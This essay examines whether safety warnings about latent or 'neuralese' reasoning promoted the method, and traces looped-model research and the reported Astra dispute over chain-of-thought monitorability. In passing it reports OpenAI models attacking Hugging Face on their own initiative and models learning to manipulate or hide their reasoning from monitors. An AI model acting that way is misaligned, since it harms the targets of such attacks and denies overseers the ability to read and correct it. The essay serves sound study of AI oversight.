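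The spies' report was not decisive either. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a leading historian of the Soviet bomb, says that it reached Moscow in October 1941 and nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Stalin approved a small project in September 1942, after intelligence about German work had also arrived. He turned it into a crash programme only after Hiroshima. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people.

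So proof that the bomb worked had far more effect than Flyorov's inference or even the stolen report. If AI companies behave at all similarly, a rival's successful product will influence them much more than anything safety researchers say about it.

Flyorov could interpret the silence because he was an expert and a regular flow of papers had stopped. He learned from it that a rival was taking the subject seriously, though he learned no physics. This is therefore another case of fear of rivals, but without a public warning. An AI company could draw the same conclusion if Google DeepMind or Meta suddenly stopped publishing on latent reasoning. It could learn much less from a silence among safety researchers, who don't build the frontier models and whose reasons for going quiet would be hard to guess.

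Silence of that kind can also make an alarm harder to check, as a case in Lewis and colleagues illustrates. In 2013 scientists reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise, and they withheld its genetic sequence as a precaution. This also limited how many groups could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually obtained samples, their results contradicted the original finding about antitoxins. Private fears about latent reasoning would also be hard to check, because the machine-learning researchers best placed to find mistakes in them would never hear the argument.

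### GPT-2 and the accusation of hype

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is much closer to the present dispute, since it involved the same industry and many of the same people. In February of that year, OpenAI announced that it had trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters but would not yet release it. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam or abuse. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model, and called this an experiment in responsible disclosure. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

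Many machine-learning researchers were scornful. Anima Anandkumar, then at Nvidia, accused OpenAI of hyping GPT-2, spreading fear and making the work impossible to reproduce. Others pointed out that the model was largely a scaled-up version of a design OpenAI had already published.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated its full-sized model. That month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had recently finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also built one and planned to publish it, but decided not to after talking to people at OpenAI and elsewhere. So the warning restrained at least one person, as well as drawing attention to the model.

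OpenAI concluded in its final report, in November, that people found GPT-2's writing convincing and extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda, but there was no strong evidence of misuse so far. Critics could fairly take this as a sign that the original alarm was overdone, though not a conclusive one, because OpenAI had warned that misuse was possible and a full-sized model had been public for less than three months.

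Nobody can say how much of the copying was due to the warning. The same announcement contained striking samples of GPT-2's writing and record scores on several tests, which would have attracted imitators anyway. The company's fear may have helped convince doubters that the model was special. But OpenAI was describing its own product, so the alarm doubled as advertising, and it was withholding something specific that outsiders could try to recreate. Safety researchers who warn about latent reasoning are mostly discussing other people's designs and aren't withholding anything. Two graduates could also copy GPT-2, but they couldn't train a frontier model with a new architecture.

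A warning can also promote a method among people who doubt the warning. Gokaslan and Cohen copied GPT-2 partly because they doubted OpenAI's policy of withholding it. They wanted to show that anyone with modest resources could copy the model, which made withholding it look pointless. A developer who considers the fear of latent reasoning overblown could likewise build such a model and publish the results to prove the critics wrong.

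## Did safety warnings put latent reasoning on the research agenda?

Machine-learning researchers were working on latent reasoning well before the warnings of 2025. It relies mainly on recurrence, in which a network feeds its own results back into itself for further processing, and Geiping and colleagues remark that the field has rediscovered recurrence in every decade. So the warnings were not the source of the idea. They may still have made it better known or encouraged a company to fund it sooner, but dates alone can't establish either effect.

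### Where the designs came from

In 2016 Alex Graves of DeepMind proposed adaptive computation time, which lets a recurrent network learn how many steps to use on each piece of input. Two years later Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues applied the idea to transformers. Their Universal Transformer ran text through the same layers repeatedly and learned when to stop. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) treats the Universal Transformer as the start of the modern line of looped models.

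Interest then dipped for practical reasons. An ordinary transformer can learn from every token of a text at once, but a model that passes its hidden state from each token to the next has to process them in order, which makes training much slower. Looping in depth, which reuses the same layers, avoids that problem, but its main attraction was saving memory. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers cared less about reusing layers as models grew larger.

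In 2023 several groups looked for ways to give a model more computation without more written reasoning. Sachin Goyal and colleagues trained models with "pause tokens", which carry no meaning but give the model extra passes before it answers. Yuntian Deng and colleagues worked on "implicit chain of thought", in which a model learns to do internally the reasoning that another model writes out. In 2024 they found that they could teach a model to do this by gradually deleting the written steps during training.

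Coconut came directly out of this work. Hao and colleagues credit Deng's group for the staged training they used. They also trace the design to theoretical papers showing that writing out reasoning makes a transformer effectively deeper.

The recurrent-depth model by Geiping and colleagues also clearly grew out of earlier research. In 2021 and 2022, researchers had trained small recurrent networks to learn general procedures, which they called "deep thinking". Geiping and colleagues adopted that work's practices of feeding the input in again at every loop and starting from random numbers. Tom Goldstein co-wrote both one of the 2022 papers and the 2025 paper on the new model. The team trained the model on 800 billion tokens using Frontier, a supercomputer at a US national laboratory. A run of that size takes more than a few weeks to arrange, so it was not a quick response to a forum post.

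### What Coconut achieved

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GPT-2, which was already five years old. They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and two sets of logic puzzles. They wrote one of the puzzle sets, ProsQA, to make the model find a path through tangled statements about made-up categories such as "lempus" and "grimpus". They also trained several variants of Coconut to see which part of the method mattered.

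| How the model learned to reason | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's staged training, with pause tokens in place of hidden states | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's staged training, with no latent steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |
| Coconut without the staged training | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
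| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |

On the mathematics problems, Coconut took 8.2 steps on average, compared with 25.0 for written reasoning, but its accuracy was 8.8 percentage points lower. Six of its steps were hidden states and the rest were the answer. On ProsQA, it did far better than written reasoning and took 14.2 steps instead of 49.4.

The training schedule accounts for nearly all of the improvement on ProsQA, a logic test, since a model that went through the same staged training without latent steps scored 95.5%. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that such variants did well and suggest that computing capacity wasn't what limited the model on these puzzles. Latent steps clearly helped only in mathematics, where they raised the score from 21.6% to 34.1%, still below the model's score when it reasoned in writing.

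Coconut was also hard to train. Without staged training from written examples, it did no better than a model that gave only the answer. Latent steps also have to run one after another during training, which is slow on hardware built for parallel work. A developer who read the paper closely in December 2024 would have seen an interesting result in a tiny model, but little reason to rebuild a large model to use the method.

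### Two timelines

In 2022 and 2023, safety researchers discussed on online forums how to oversee a model by reading its reasoning, and what might stop this from working. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and *AI 2027*'s lead author, recalled in a March 2025 forum comment that he had been talking since 2023 about one such danger, that training a model not to write down bad thoughts would teach it to hide them.

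In the same comment, he predicted that within a few years researchers would find they could improve performance by training models to think in neuralese, for instance through recurrence. He thought executives would then have to abandon readable reasoning, fall behind their competitors, or coordinate with one another and with governments. He didn't expect them to coordinate. When he wrote this, Coconut and the model by Geiping and colleagues were already public.

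| Date | Research | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Adaptive computation time | |
| 2018 | Universal Transformer | |
| 2022–2023 | Pause tokens and implicit chain of thought (2023) | Forum discussion of readable reasoning |
| December 2024 | Coconut | |
| January 2025 | | Biddulph's forum post about Coconut |
| February 2025 | Recurrent-depth model by Geiping and colleagues | |
| March 2025 | | Kokotajlo's comment |
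| April 2025 | | *AI 2027* |
| July 2025 | *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* | Position paper by Korbak and colleagues |
| October 2025 | Ouro | |
| July 2026 | Nanbeige4.2-3B and Loopie | |

Research on latent reasoning clearly prompted at least two of the warnings. Biddulph was reacting to Coconut, and Korbak and colleagues cite both Coconut and the recurrent-depth model.

The forum discussion of 2022 and 2023 is harder to rule out as an influence because it came before Coconut. But Hao and colleagues explain where their idea came from, and their explanation is sufficient without a safety forum. They do cite, as technical results, two papers co-written by Samuel Bowman, who later endorsed the position paper by Korbak and colleagues. One shows that models' written explanations can be unfaithful, and the other studies how models use meaningless filler, such as rows of dots, for hidden computation.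 So experiments by people who worry about oversight did contribute to this literature in a small way, as any relevant experiment would, but this doesn't show that a warning inspired it.

### A warning that makes the case for the method

Biddulph's post, published on the Effective Altruism Forum a little over a month after the Coconut paper, is a good place to look for accidental promotion. Biddulph attributes the complaint quoted earlier, about computing wasted on words like "the" and "is", to an imagined capabilities researcher, someone whose job is to make models more able. The researcher adds that many useful thoughts may be impossible to put into words, and that a transformer already has a perfectly good hidden state to think with.

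Biddulph reports Coconut's results fairly, including the drop in accuracy on mathematics, and notes that the puzzles were toy problems and that pause tokens did nearly as well. But Biddulph also argues that the method could matter more than one would expect from these results, because advanced mathematics and scientific research involve exploring several paths at once. Biddulph even suggests that forcing models to think in English might be a familiar mistake, in which researchers build human knowledge into a system and end up limiting it.

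This would trouble anyone worried about attention hazards, because a sceptical engineer could finish the post more interested in latent reasoning than the table above justifies. But the imagined researcher says very little that Meta's researchers hadn't already said. The Coconut paper had already stated in its abstract that most words serve only to make the text coherent. The post added some speculation about harder problems for people who read such papers. It introduced the idea to those who don't, but few readers of the Effective Altruism Forum are in a position to build a frontier model.

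In the rest of the post, Biddulph argues against using the method. He asks people who work at AI companies to oppose techniques like Coconut, because readable models are easier to train, test and debug and the benefits of this line of research are "very ambiguous". He also suggests passing laws early, before companies have invested in latent reasoning and have a reason to fight them. This advice depends on the warning coming before the investment, so waiting until the danger was obvious would make no sense.

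Biddulph did consider the risk of encouraging adoption, but in relation to research, not the post itself. There might be ways to make Coconut easier to interpret, but Biddulph was unlikely to work on them, partly because a slightly more readable version might persuade companies to try a method they would otherwise have avoided. Biddulph was right to weigh this, because a partial fix removes one of a developer's reasons for avoiding the method, whereas a description of the method's appeal mostly repeats what its inventors have said. The drawback of this caution is that if companies adopt latent reasoning anyway, they will have fewer tools for overseeing it.

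### The reasons researchers give

The introductions to papers on latent reasoning give motives other than safety warnings. If warnings had drawn people into the field, their papers might show some trace of it.

Hao and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which language areas stay largely inactive during many kinds of reasoning. They also object that a language model uses about the same amount of computation on every token, although most tokens only keep the prose fluent and a few require real planning. Geiping and colleagues think it wasteful to reduce computation-heavy internal reasoning to one token at a time. They add that a looped model needs less memory than one that writes long chains of thought, and that it does more computation per parameter, so the chips training it spend less time exchanging data. They also hope that a small model with a lot of computation will learn general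 strategies instead of memorising.

The survey by Zhu and colleagues is mainly about bandwidth. It opens with a diagram comparing how many bits a token and a hidden state can carry. The comparison closely resembles a calculation in *AI 2027*, which had appeared three months earlier, but this is weak evidence that the warning supplied the argument. Anyone who knows the size of a model's vocabulary can do the calculation, and Geiping and colleagues had made the same complaint without the numbers in February, before *AI 2027* came out.

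The later looped models were built for efficiency. A team led from ByteDance and several universities designed the Ouro models to get more ability out of a fixed number of parameters, and Zhu and colleagues report that versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match ordinary models with 4 and 8 billion on most tests. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026), by a laboratory at the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin, describes an attempt to fit a capable general-purpose agent into 3 billion parameters. In *Loop the Loopies!* (2026), Gao, Chen and colleagues at IQuest Research aim for a looped model that outperforms an ordinary one that costs the same to train.

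None of these introductions cites a safety warning. Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, writing in 2026 after all the warnings in the table, also begin with a technical complaint. They show a Gemini model that picks 42 as its secret number in a guessing game, then answers "lower" when the user guesses 42. Other researchers at the company had helped write the position paper on keeping reasoning readable in 2025.

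If a paper's introduction doesn't mention safety warnings, that is only moderate evidence that they didn't prompt the work. Researchers cite the technical work they build on, and few would write that they took up a subject because a forecaster was afraid of it. If an executive read *AI 2027* and moved ten engineers onto recurrence, the resulting papers wouldn't mention it. The introductions do show that each project had sufficient reasons apart from the warnings.

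### Counting papers before and after

Nobody appears to have published a proper count of papers by year, which would be needed to compare the numbers before and after the warnings. *Looped Transformers* (2026) is no substitute because it is a narrative review that began with studies its authors had already collected and added others from searches in October 2026. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a forum post from later in 2025, says only that a "double-digit number" of papers on making language models recurrent had appeared in the past year.

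Mozer and colleagues list 18 examples of models that loop in depth, which gives a rough count by year. Three are dated 2024, ten are dated 2025, and five are dated 2026. Someone who blamed the warnings could point to the increase from three to ten.

Counting the listed papers by year has several problems. The list is a set of examples, and authors tend to pick recent ones. The 2026 figure covers only part of the year. Publication dates also lag behind the work. The same paper dates Coconut to 2025, when it was formally published, although it had been online since December 2024. The count would therefore put Coconut in the same period as the warnings it provoked.

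The most serious difficulty is that both timelines have a common cause, OpenAI's release of o1 in September 2024. o1 was trained to write long chains of thought, and it showed that models perform better when given more time to reason. Long written reasoning is also slow and expensive, so researchers looked for a cheaper way to get the same benefit. Geiping and colleagues present their model as an alternative to long written reasoning. o1's reasoning was also readable, which gave safety researchers something worth protecting, and Biddulph's post begins with it. Papers and warnings would both have multiplied in 2025 even if neither group had read the other's work.

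A better test would compare latent reasoning with another way to reduce the compute that reasoning takes, one that nobody had warned about. If the number of papers on each tripled in 2025, the warnings probably made little difference. If papers on latent reasoning grew much faster, the warnings might be the reason, but so might a promising result such as Coconut. The test would still measure only academic publishing, and the adoption that matters most happens inside companies that publish little about their designs.

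### Did *AI 2027* start the discussion?

People sometimes credit *AI 2027* with starting most of the public technical discussion of neuralese. It was widely read, and a leading company in its story adopts neuralese in 2027, so it must have introduced many people to the word.

The word "neuralese" came from machine learning. Jacob Andreas, Anca Dragan and Dan Klein used it in *Translating Neuralese* in 2017 for the messages that cooperating neural networks learn to send one another. Dragan later co-wrote the position paper with Korbak and others. Biddulph used the word in a public warning about latent reasoning in January 2025, and Kokotajlo did so in March, both before *AI 2027*.

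*AI 2027* gave forum discussion a common reference. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives the information lost in text as its first argument for a switch to neuralese, and quotes the calculation from *AI 2027* to show how much is lost. But the post also draws on Coconut, the recurrent-depth model and an earlier prediction market about whether powerful AI will reason mainly in text. Its author had spent a year talking to people about the question, so the discussion had several sources.

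The word "neuralese" has hardly caught on among the people who build these models. The introductions to the papers on Coconut, Ouro, Loopie and the recurrent-depth model use "latent", "looped" or "recurrent", and so does the survey. If *AI 2027* had started the technical discussion, some of its vocabulary would probably appear in these papers. It popularised the name among forecasters, safety researchers and interested outsiders, while engineers kept their own terms.

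The discussion of "neuralese" also publicized reasons the method might fail. An engineer who looked up the term after reading *AI 2027* could have found *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, which gives six arguments for expecting the switch and seven against. Its author remained undecided. One argument against is that companies rarely let a training run last longer than about six months, so a model that takes longer to process each piece of text will be trained on less text. Another is that developers and customers use readable reasoning to find out why a model has gone wrong. A third is that people had long been trying to make recurrent language models work, and none had worked at large scale when the post was written.

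### Money and loop counts

Warnings might still have encouraged companies to invest sooner, but the history of loop counts suggests that costs had much more influence on what they built.

Geiping and colleagues trained their model with an average of 32 loops. Eight months later Ouro used four, and in July 2026 both Nanbeige4.2-3B and Loopie used two. Anyone who adopted recurrence because the warnings made large amounts of hidden reasoning sound powerful would presumably have wanted more loops.

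The returns from extra loops fell quickly in Ouro. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the smaller base model scored 41.2% with one loop, 60.4% with two, 66.7% with three and 67.5% with four. Its score fell when it ran more than the four loops it had trained with, dropping to 64.5% at eight. Nanbeige4.2-3B's developers found that using more than two passes improved results only marginally and made training much slower and less stable.

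Gao and colleagues point out that many earlier successes had used a flattering comparison. Looping a model four times also roughly quadruples the cost of training it, so they say that the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro should compete with an ordinary model of about 2.6 × 4 = 10.4 billion parameters. Ouro matches models with 8 billion. On that reckoning it saves memory but not computation, which is a poor bargain for a frontier developer whose biggest constraint is computing power. (They apply the same rule to the recurrent-depth model and get 3.5 × 32 = 112 billion, which is too harsh. Only about 1.5 billion of its parameters are inside the loop, and Geiping and colleagues put the equivalent at 50 billion.)

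Gao and colleagues designed Loopie to beat an ordinary model in a fair comparison. They halved the number of stored layers and ran each one twice. This freed memory, which let them process more text at once and train more efficiently, so they could make the model somewhat bigger. Loopie did about 1.4 times as much arithmetic as the ordinary model, but each training step took the same time. It pulled ahead after about 600 billion tokens. They used only two loops because the benefit of adding more fell off rapidly.

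A measured result like this gives a large company a reason to invest that a warning can't. It may not be enough, since *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites scaling research in which each extra loop adds substantially less than a new block of layers would. Researchers are also still trying to increase the number of loops. In October 2026, the month after the press reports about Astra, *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) reported tests of up to 32 loops in models of at most 500 million parameters, again with diminishing returns, and *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) offered a recipe for going past two loops in models of up to about 1.7 billion parameters. Most of this work had probably begun before the press reports, but if a rival's adoption speeds up research, the effect should start to show in papers from 2027.

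Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, gave money to Geiping and colleagues' team, which researched latent reasoning, though not because of a warning. The team thanks Open Philanthropy for its support, alongside Capital One and Amazon, but doesn't say what the grant was for. It may have paid for something else.

Of these papers, the one on Ouro has the clearest trace of a warning. In a section on whether a model's reasoning is faithful, Zhu and colleagues cite Korbak and colleagues, along with three other works, as evidence that ordinary models often settle on an answer first and then write reasoning to justify it. They argue that looping is better in this respect. To test this, they asked Ouro whether pairs of questions from Quora meant the same thing, and looked at its provisional answer after each loop. Only 361 of 1,000 answers were the same after the second loop as after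 the fourth, so the later loops often changed the answer instead of just confirming it.

That is a reasonable finding about what causes the answer, but an overseer needs to know why the answer changed, and a provisional answer after each loop doesn't explain that. In later tests by Wang and colleagues, raising Ouro's loop count made it harder to monitor on some tasks, which also suggests that a model can have one of the two properties without the other.

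Zhu and colleagues did not need the position paper to discover latent reasoning. Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers, and with only three months between them, the Ouro project was very likely under way before the warning appeared. Zhu and colleagues instead used the warning's admission that written reasoning is unreliable as an argument for replacing written reasoning. Korbak and colleagues could hardly have left the admission out, because it is true and their case would have been weaker without it.

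## What happened when OpenAI was reported to use recurrent depth in Astra?

Until September 2026, the looped models that outsiders knew about were research projects, nearly all of them far smaller than a frontier model. On 1 September, Amir Efrati reported in The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, which it was about to release. His source, an unnamed person who knew about Astra's development, said that the technique had improved Astra's performance, but that Astra and other models like it would reveal less of their thinking.

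Efrati wrote that the leaked technique resembled the one Geiping and colleagues had described, and that OpenAI researchers had joined rivals a year earlier in a paper on preserving readable reasoning, which cited that work. Without that 2025 paper's warning, news that a company was reusing some of its model's layers might have interested only engineers. The warning gave journalists a reason to cover the design choice, which put OpenAI under scrutiny but also brought the design to a much larger audience.

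### The first reactions

Safety researchers were already worried. In July several of OpenAI's models had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on their own initiative, and investigators had relied heavily on the models' written reasoning to work out what happened. Daniel Kokotajlo first responded to the Astra report with three words of profanity. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Hashim quotes this line near the top of his article.

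Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs a standards organisation, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry (Kahn 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*). Within hours, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the same charge in a headline, describing OpenAI as "poised to cross an AI safety redline" (Marcus 2026, *Red Alert*).

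These people were reacting to a leak from one anonymous source, and most of them said so. But their strongest sentences spread most widely. Greenblatt had added that the amount of recurrence seemed limited, so Astra would still depend on written reasoning, though to a lesser extent. He worried most that OpenAI would scale it up. A reader who saw only the line about the single worst development would have been much more alarmed about Astra than Greenblatt was.

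Adler's charge also depends on there having been a red line to cross. The closest written statement of one was the 2025 position paper, in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to "consider the impact" of their decisions on monitorability. A company could do this, publish its results, and go ahead with a looped model without going against the paper. Some safety researchers held a stricter view. According to Hashim, they saw any step that weakens monitorability as "crossing the Rubicon", because they wanted to establish a norm that no company should ever trade monitorability for performance. OpenAI had not agreed to that norm.

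TNW's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) pointed out that people from both camps helped write the paper. Pachocki was one of its authors, and others came from Redwood, where Greenblatt works.

### "Within a factor of two"

About four hours after the story broke, Pachocki replied on X that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's model from 2023, and that OpenAI cared deeply about monitoring the chain of thought. He didn't deny that Astra used recurrence.

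OpenAI has never published GPT-4's number of layers, so outsiders can't convert this ratio into a count of operations, but it is still informative. In the earlier example of a 32-layer model, looping the whole stack twice doubled the opaque serial depth, while a hundred latent steps in the style of Coconut multiplied it by a hundred. If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is close to the first case. It can do somewhat more serial computation than GPT-4 could before it has to write something down, and it still has to write out its reasoning for long problems.

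Thomas Larsen, who works with Kokotajlo at the AI Futures Project, had called the report "very bad if true". After the reply, he said it was great news that the design was less bad than he had assumed, but urged companies to go no further. Kokotajlo thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low.

Others wanted to know how firm the limit was. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood pointed out that OpenAI would have the option of massively increasing the recurrence if it pushed the technique further. Whether it could do so easily depends on how it trained Astra. The model by Geiping and colleagues kept working when run for 64 loops, a number rarely used in its training, whereas Ouro got worse when run for more loops than it was trained with. OpenAI hasn't said which model Astra resembles. People outside the company couldn't check the factor of two either. When Hashim asked OpenAI for more detail, it referred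 him to Pachocki's post.

Still, outsiders had no figure for Astra's depth until OpenAI's chief scientist gave one a few hours after people raised the alarm. That counts in favour of speaking out, even if the first reactions were overheated.

### The release and Pachocki's essay

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. In its *Safety overview* (2026), a summary of the system card, the company acknowledged that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

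So the critics were right that monitorability had fallen, but it was much less clear that they were right about the cause. Tomek Korbak, the position paper's first author, who was by then working at OpenAI, attributed the fall to a jump in intelligence and said neither the architecture nor direct pressure on the chain of thought was responsible. OpenAI told Axios, for *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026), that Astra wrote out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but that this was not intentional.

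On 6 September Pachocki published the longer explanation he had promised, an essay called *An Alien Mind*. He writes that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and gives three causes. A model's reasoning is now mixed with its messages to people, tools and other AI systems, and since developers have to supervise many of those messages, they can no longer leave the reasoning entirely unsupervised. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. And better pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, makes models much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning.

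The list doesn't include architecture, and the essay gives no new details about Astra's design. Two months later, Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers reported in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that some architectural changes improve a model's reasoning without a chain of thought. They treat this ability as an imperfect proxy for lower monitorability. The result doesn't show that Astra's loops reduced its monitorability, but it was reasonable for critics to ask whether they had.

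Pachocki's essay is also a public warning about monitorability, from a more influential person than any of the critics, and it carries some of the same risks. If monitoring is fading for reasons unrelated to architecture, a rival gives up less by adding loops, and a manager who wants to add them could use the essay as justification. But Pachocki also expects AI progress to be increasingly limited by how confident developers are in their monitoring, which would give companies a selfish reason to keep it. He calls for mandatory safety standards and voluntary slowdowns.

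### What OpenAI's researchers said about talking

Pachocki had begun his post of 2 September by saying that he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting", as quoted by TNW. This is the fear of rivals described earlier, in this case set off by a false rumour.

Micah Carroll, who works at OpenAI on preparing for AI that improves itself, made the same argument more bluntly. He wrote that a race to the bottom on monitorability because of a false belief that OpenAI was using neuralese models "would be incredibly stupid". Carroll was not telling people to keep quiet about monitorability, since he publicly described Astra's drop in it as important, said there might be limited time to deal with the problem, and argued that developers should agree on shared limits.

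Linch names Carroll when discussing OpenAI's objection to the criticism, but paraphrases the objection as a fear of "manifesting" the hated thing, which is broader than what Carroll wrote. Pachocki and Carroll were worried about a false statement, so a critic can answer them by getting the facts right. Under Linch's version, even accurate warnings would be suspect, because merely talking about neuralese could help bring it about. Linch was writing less than a day after the story broke and made allowances for hasty wording at OpenAI. The paraphrase deserves the same allowance, but it is not a reliable account of what OpenAI's researchers believed.

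Whether the belief was false depends on what counts as neuralese. Carroll and Korbak used the word, or an equivalent, only for a model that can reason at length without writing anything. Korbak wrote that the day a frontier lab trained a large recurrent model would be one of the darkest of the current era, and that it had not yet come. Linch described Astra as "partially using neuralese", because its internal numbers pass through a loop before it writes the next token. Both descriptions fit the reported facts. But a rival who heard only that OpenAI was using neuralese would probably imagine something far more drastic than a doubling of depth.

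Joshua Achiam, also of OpenAI, objected to Efrati's leak itself. He refused to confirm or deny the report, but argued that news stories disclosing how a company trains or runs its frontier models help competitors catch up. He thought only an extraordinary public interest could justify such a disclosure. His objection would apply even if the article were entirely accurate and no safety researcher had commented on it.

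Achiam's argument is also in tension with Pachocki's. Publishing the number of loops, the layers involved and the range used in training would have been the surest way to end confusion about Astra, but a competitor could have used all of that information. OpenAI released a single ratio, which revealed little to competitors and left sceptics with much to be suspicious about.

### The critics feared a race too

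Several of the safety experts who spoke to Kahn were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying OpenAI's use of looping. They feared that the technique would become normal and that companies would extend it until nobody could read their models' reasoning. Kokotajlo told Pachocki that even if OpenAI went no further, "others might".

So both sides expected the same race but disagreed about what would start it. Pachocki and Carroll thought rivals might imitate the inaccurate descriptions of Astra in news stories, while the critics thought rivals might imitate Astra's actual design. If the critics are right, correcting the news stories would only partly help, because a rival could understand Astra correctly and still decide that it was acceptable to use one more loop than OpenAI did.

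A precedent influences only people who know about it, and by protesting, the critics told more people that the leading company had used recurrent depth. But the protests also made other companies less likely to want a week of hostile headlines by following OpenAI's example, and an engineer at one of them who opposed the design could now cite the reaction. It is unclear how strong this deterrent was. OpenAI went ahead with the release two days after the leak, so a rival might equally have concluded that it could withstand the outcry.

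The protest could both weaken the precedent and advertise it. Which effect was larger depends largely on how many rivals would have heard of Astra's design anyway. At the frontier developers, nearly everyone who mattered probably would have, because the industry press had reported the design and Astra was the most closely watched model of the year.

### Linch's replies

Linch accepted that talking about neuralese has "some real costs" and that writers have a duty not to overdramatise, but gave three reasons for discussing it anyway.

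Linch's first reason is that the people building such models are far more responsible for them than the people complaining. This is hard to dispute as a judgement about blame, but it doesn't settle whether complaining helps, since someone can be blameless and still make matters worse. The argument is stronger as a reply to OpenAI. OpenAI had the most direct control of anyone in the dispute over whether Astra's successors would use more loops, so it is odd for it to attribute the danger to other people's posts.

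The second reason, that the laboratories already know about neuralese, addresses the suggestion that a warning might teach them the method, but not Pachocki's worry about what they believed OpenAI was doing. There is a little direct evidence on that point. Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote during the dispute that he was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but that a slide towards large numbers of loops seemed "super bad". Nanda had heard the correction, accepted it, and drawn the opposite conclusion from the one Pachocki feared. But the people who set a rival's research budget may be less well informed, or may not trust a competitor's figure.

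Linch's remaining argument is the earlier one that outsiders can't act on a danger they haven't heard of. The post asks journalists to investigate and suggests that OpenAI's employees push for reform or resign. TNW reported that OpenAI and other signatories of the European Union's code of practice must send the EU's AI Office a report on each model's evaluations and safety measures by the time the model reaches the market, so that office should have learned something without a leak. Legislators elsewhere and the public have no such channel. The argument is strongest for information that OpenAI would not have volunteered. That may well include the use of recurrent depth, but it doesn't include the decline in monitorability, which OpenAI published on release day.

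If the purpose is to inform the public, though, the information has to be right. A legislator who believes that none of Astra's reasoning can be read would want rules that don't fit the actual model, and the company's lobbyists could easily point out the mistake.

### What a rival could learn, and from whom

A competitor received information from several sources in the same week, some more useful than others, but people argued about "the publicity" as if it were one thing.

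| Source | What a competitor could learn | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Leak, 1 September | A frontier developer had used recurrent depth, reportedly with better performance | Number of loops, layers involved, training method |
| Pachocki's reply, 2 September | Astra's depth was at most about twice GPT-4's | The rest of the design |
| Release, 3 September | How capable Astra was | How much of this was due to recurrence |
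| Safety researchers' alarm | Experts feared what much deeper recurrence would do to oversight | Whether much deeper recurrence works |

The leak itself gave rival companies the most useful information. No one had publicly shown that looping worked in a frontier model, and that had been one of the better reasons for a company not to try it. Now the people in charge of architecture at those companies had a report that OpenAI had tried it and kept it.

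After Astra's release, the machine-learning writer Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, called it probably the best model he had used. He also reports that it scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test that mixes logic puzzles with generalisation to new problems, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. Nobody outside OpenAI can say how much looping contributed to the improvement, and OpenAI had changed much else. But even without a controlled experiment, the leak and the score together give an engineer a persuasive case for funding to try recurrence.

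Without the leak, competitors would have found Astra's success much harder to copy. They could see that Astra wrote out less of its reasoning, and Greenblatt remarked that it seemed to solve hard competition mathematics "entirely in its head". But better pretraining can produce the same effect, as Pachocki's essay makes clear, so competitors could not have told from the outside that Astra used recurrent depth.

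Pachocki's reply may also have helped competitors slightly by revealing that OpenAI was using recurrence sparingly. That gives them a hint to start with a small amount of recurrence, which is also less dangerous than a large amount.

By comparison, the alarm contained almost no technical information. None of the critics knew how Astra worked, and they were worried about a future model with far more loops. If every safety researcher had stayed silent that week, rivals would still have had the leak, the product and, if he had still written it, Pachocki's reply. The alarm could, however, spread the news to people who don't follow The Information, and could introduce mistakes in the process.

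### What the coverage added

Kahn's article in Fortune, a business magazine, ran under a headline about safety experts' warnings, but it also contained the best advertisement for looped models in the episode. Kahn wrote that these models can match ordinary ones while using 50% to 90% less computing power, at a time when business customers were complaining about the cost of AI. He added that hiding part of the reasoning makes a model harder for competitors to copy by training on its outputs.

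The figure is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' calculation that Ouro saved memory but not computation. Kahn also wrote that the final answer is the only natural language a looped model produces. This is wrong about Astra and about looped models in general, which can write a chain of thought like any other model. An executive who relied on this article would have thought looping both far cheaper and far more opaque than it is. This is the confusion Pachocki had in mind. The safety experts' alarm prompted the article, but none of the people Kahn quotes made either mistake.

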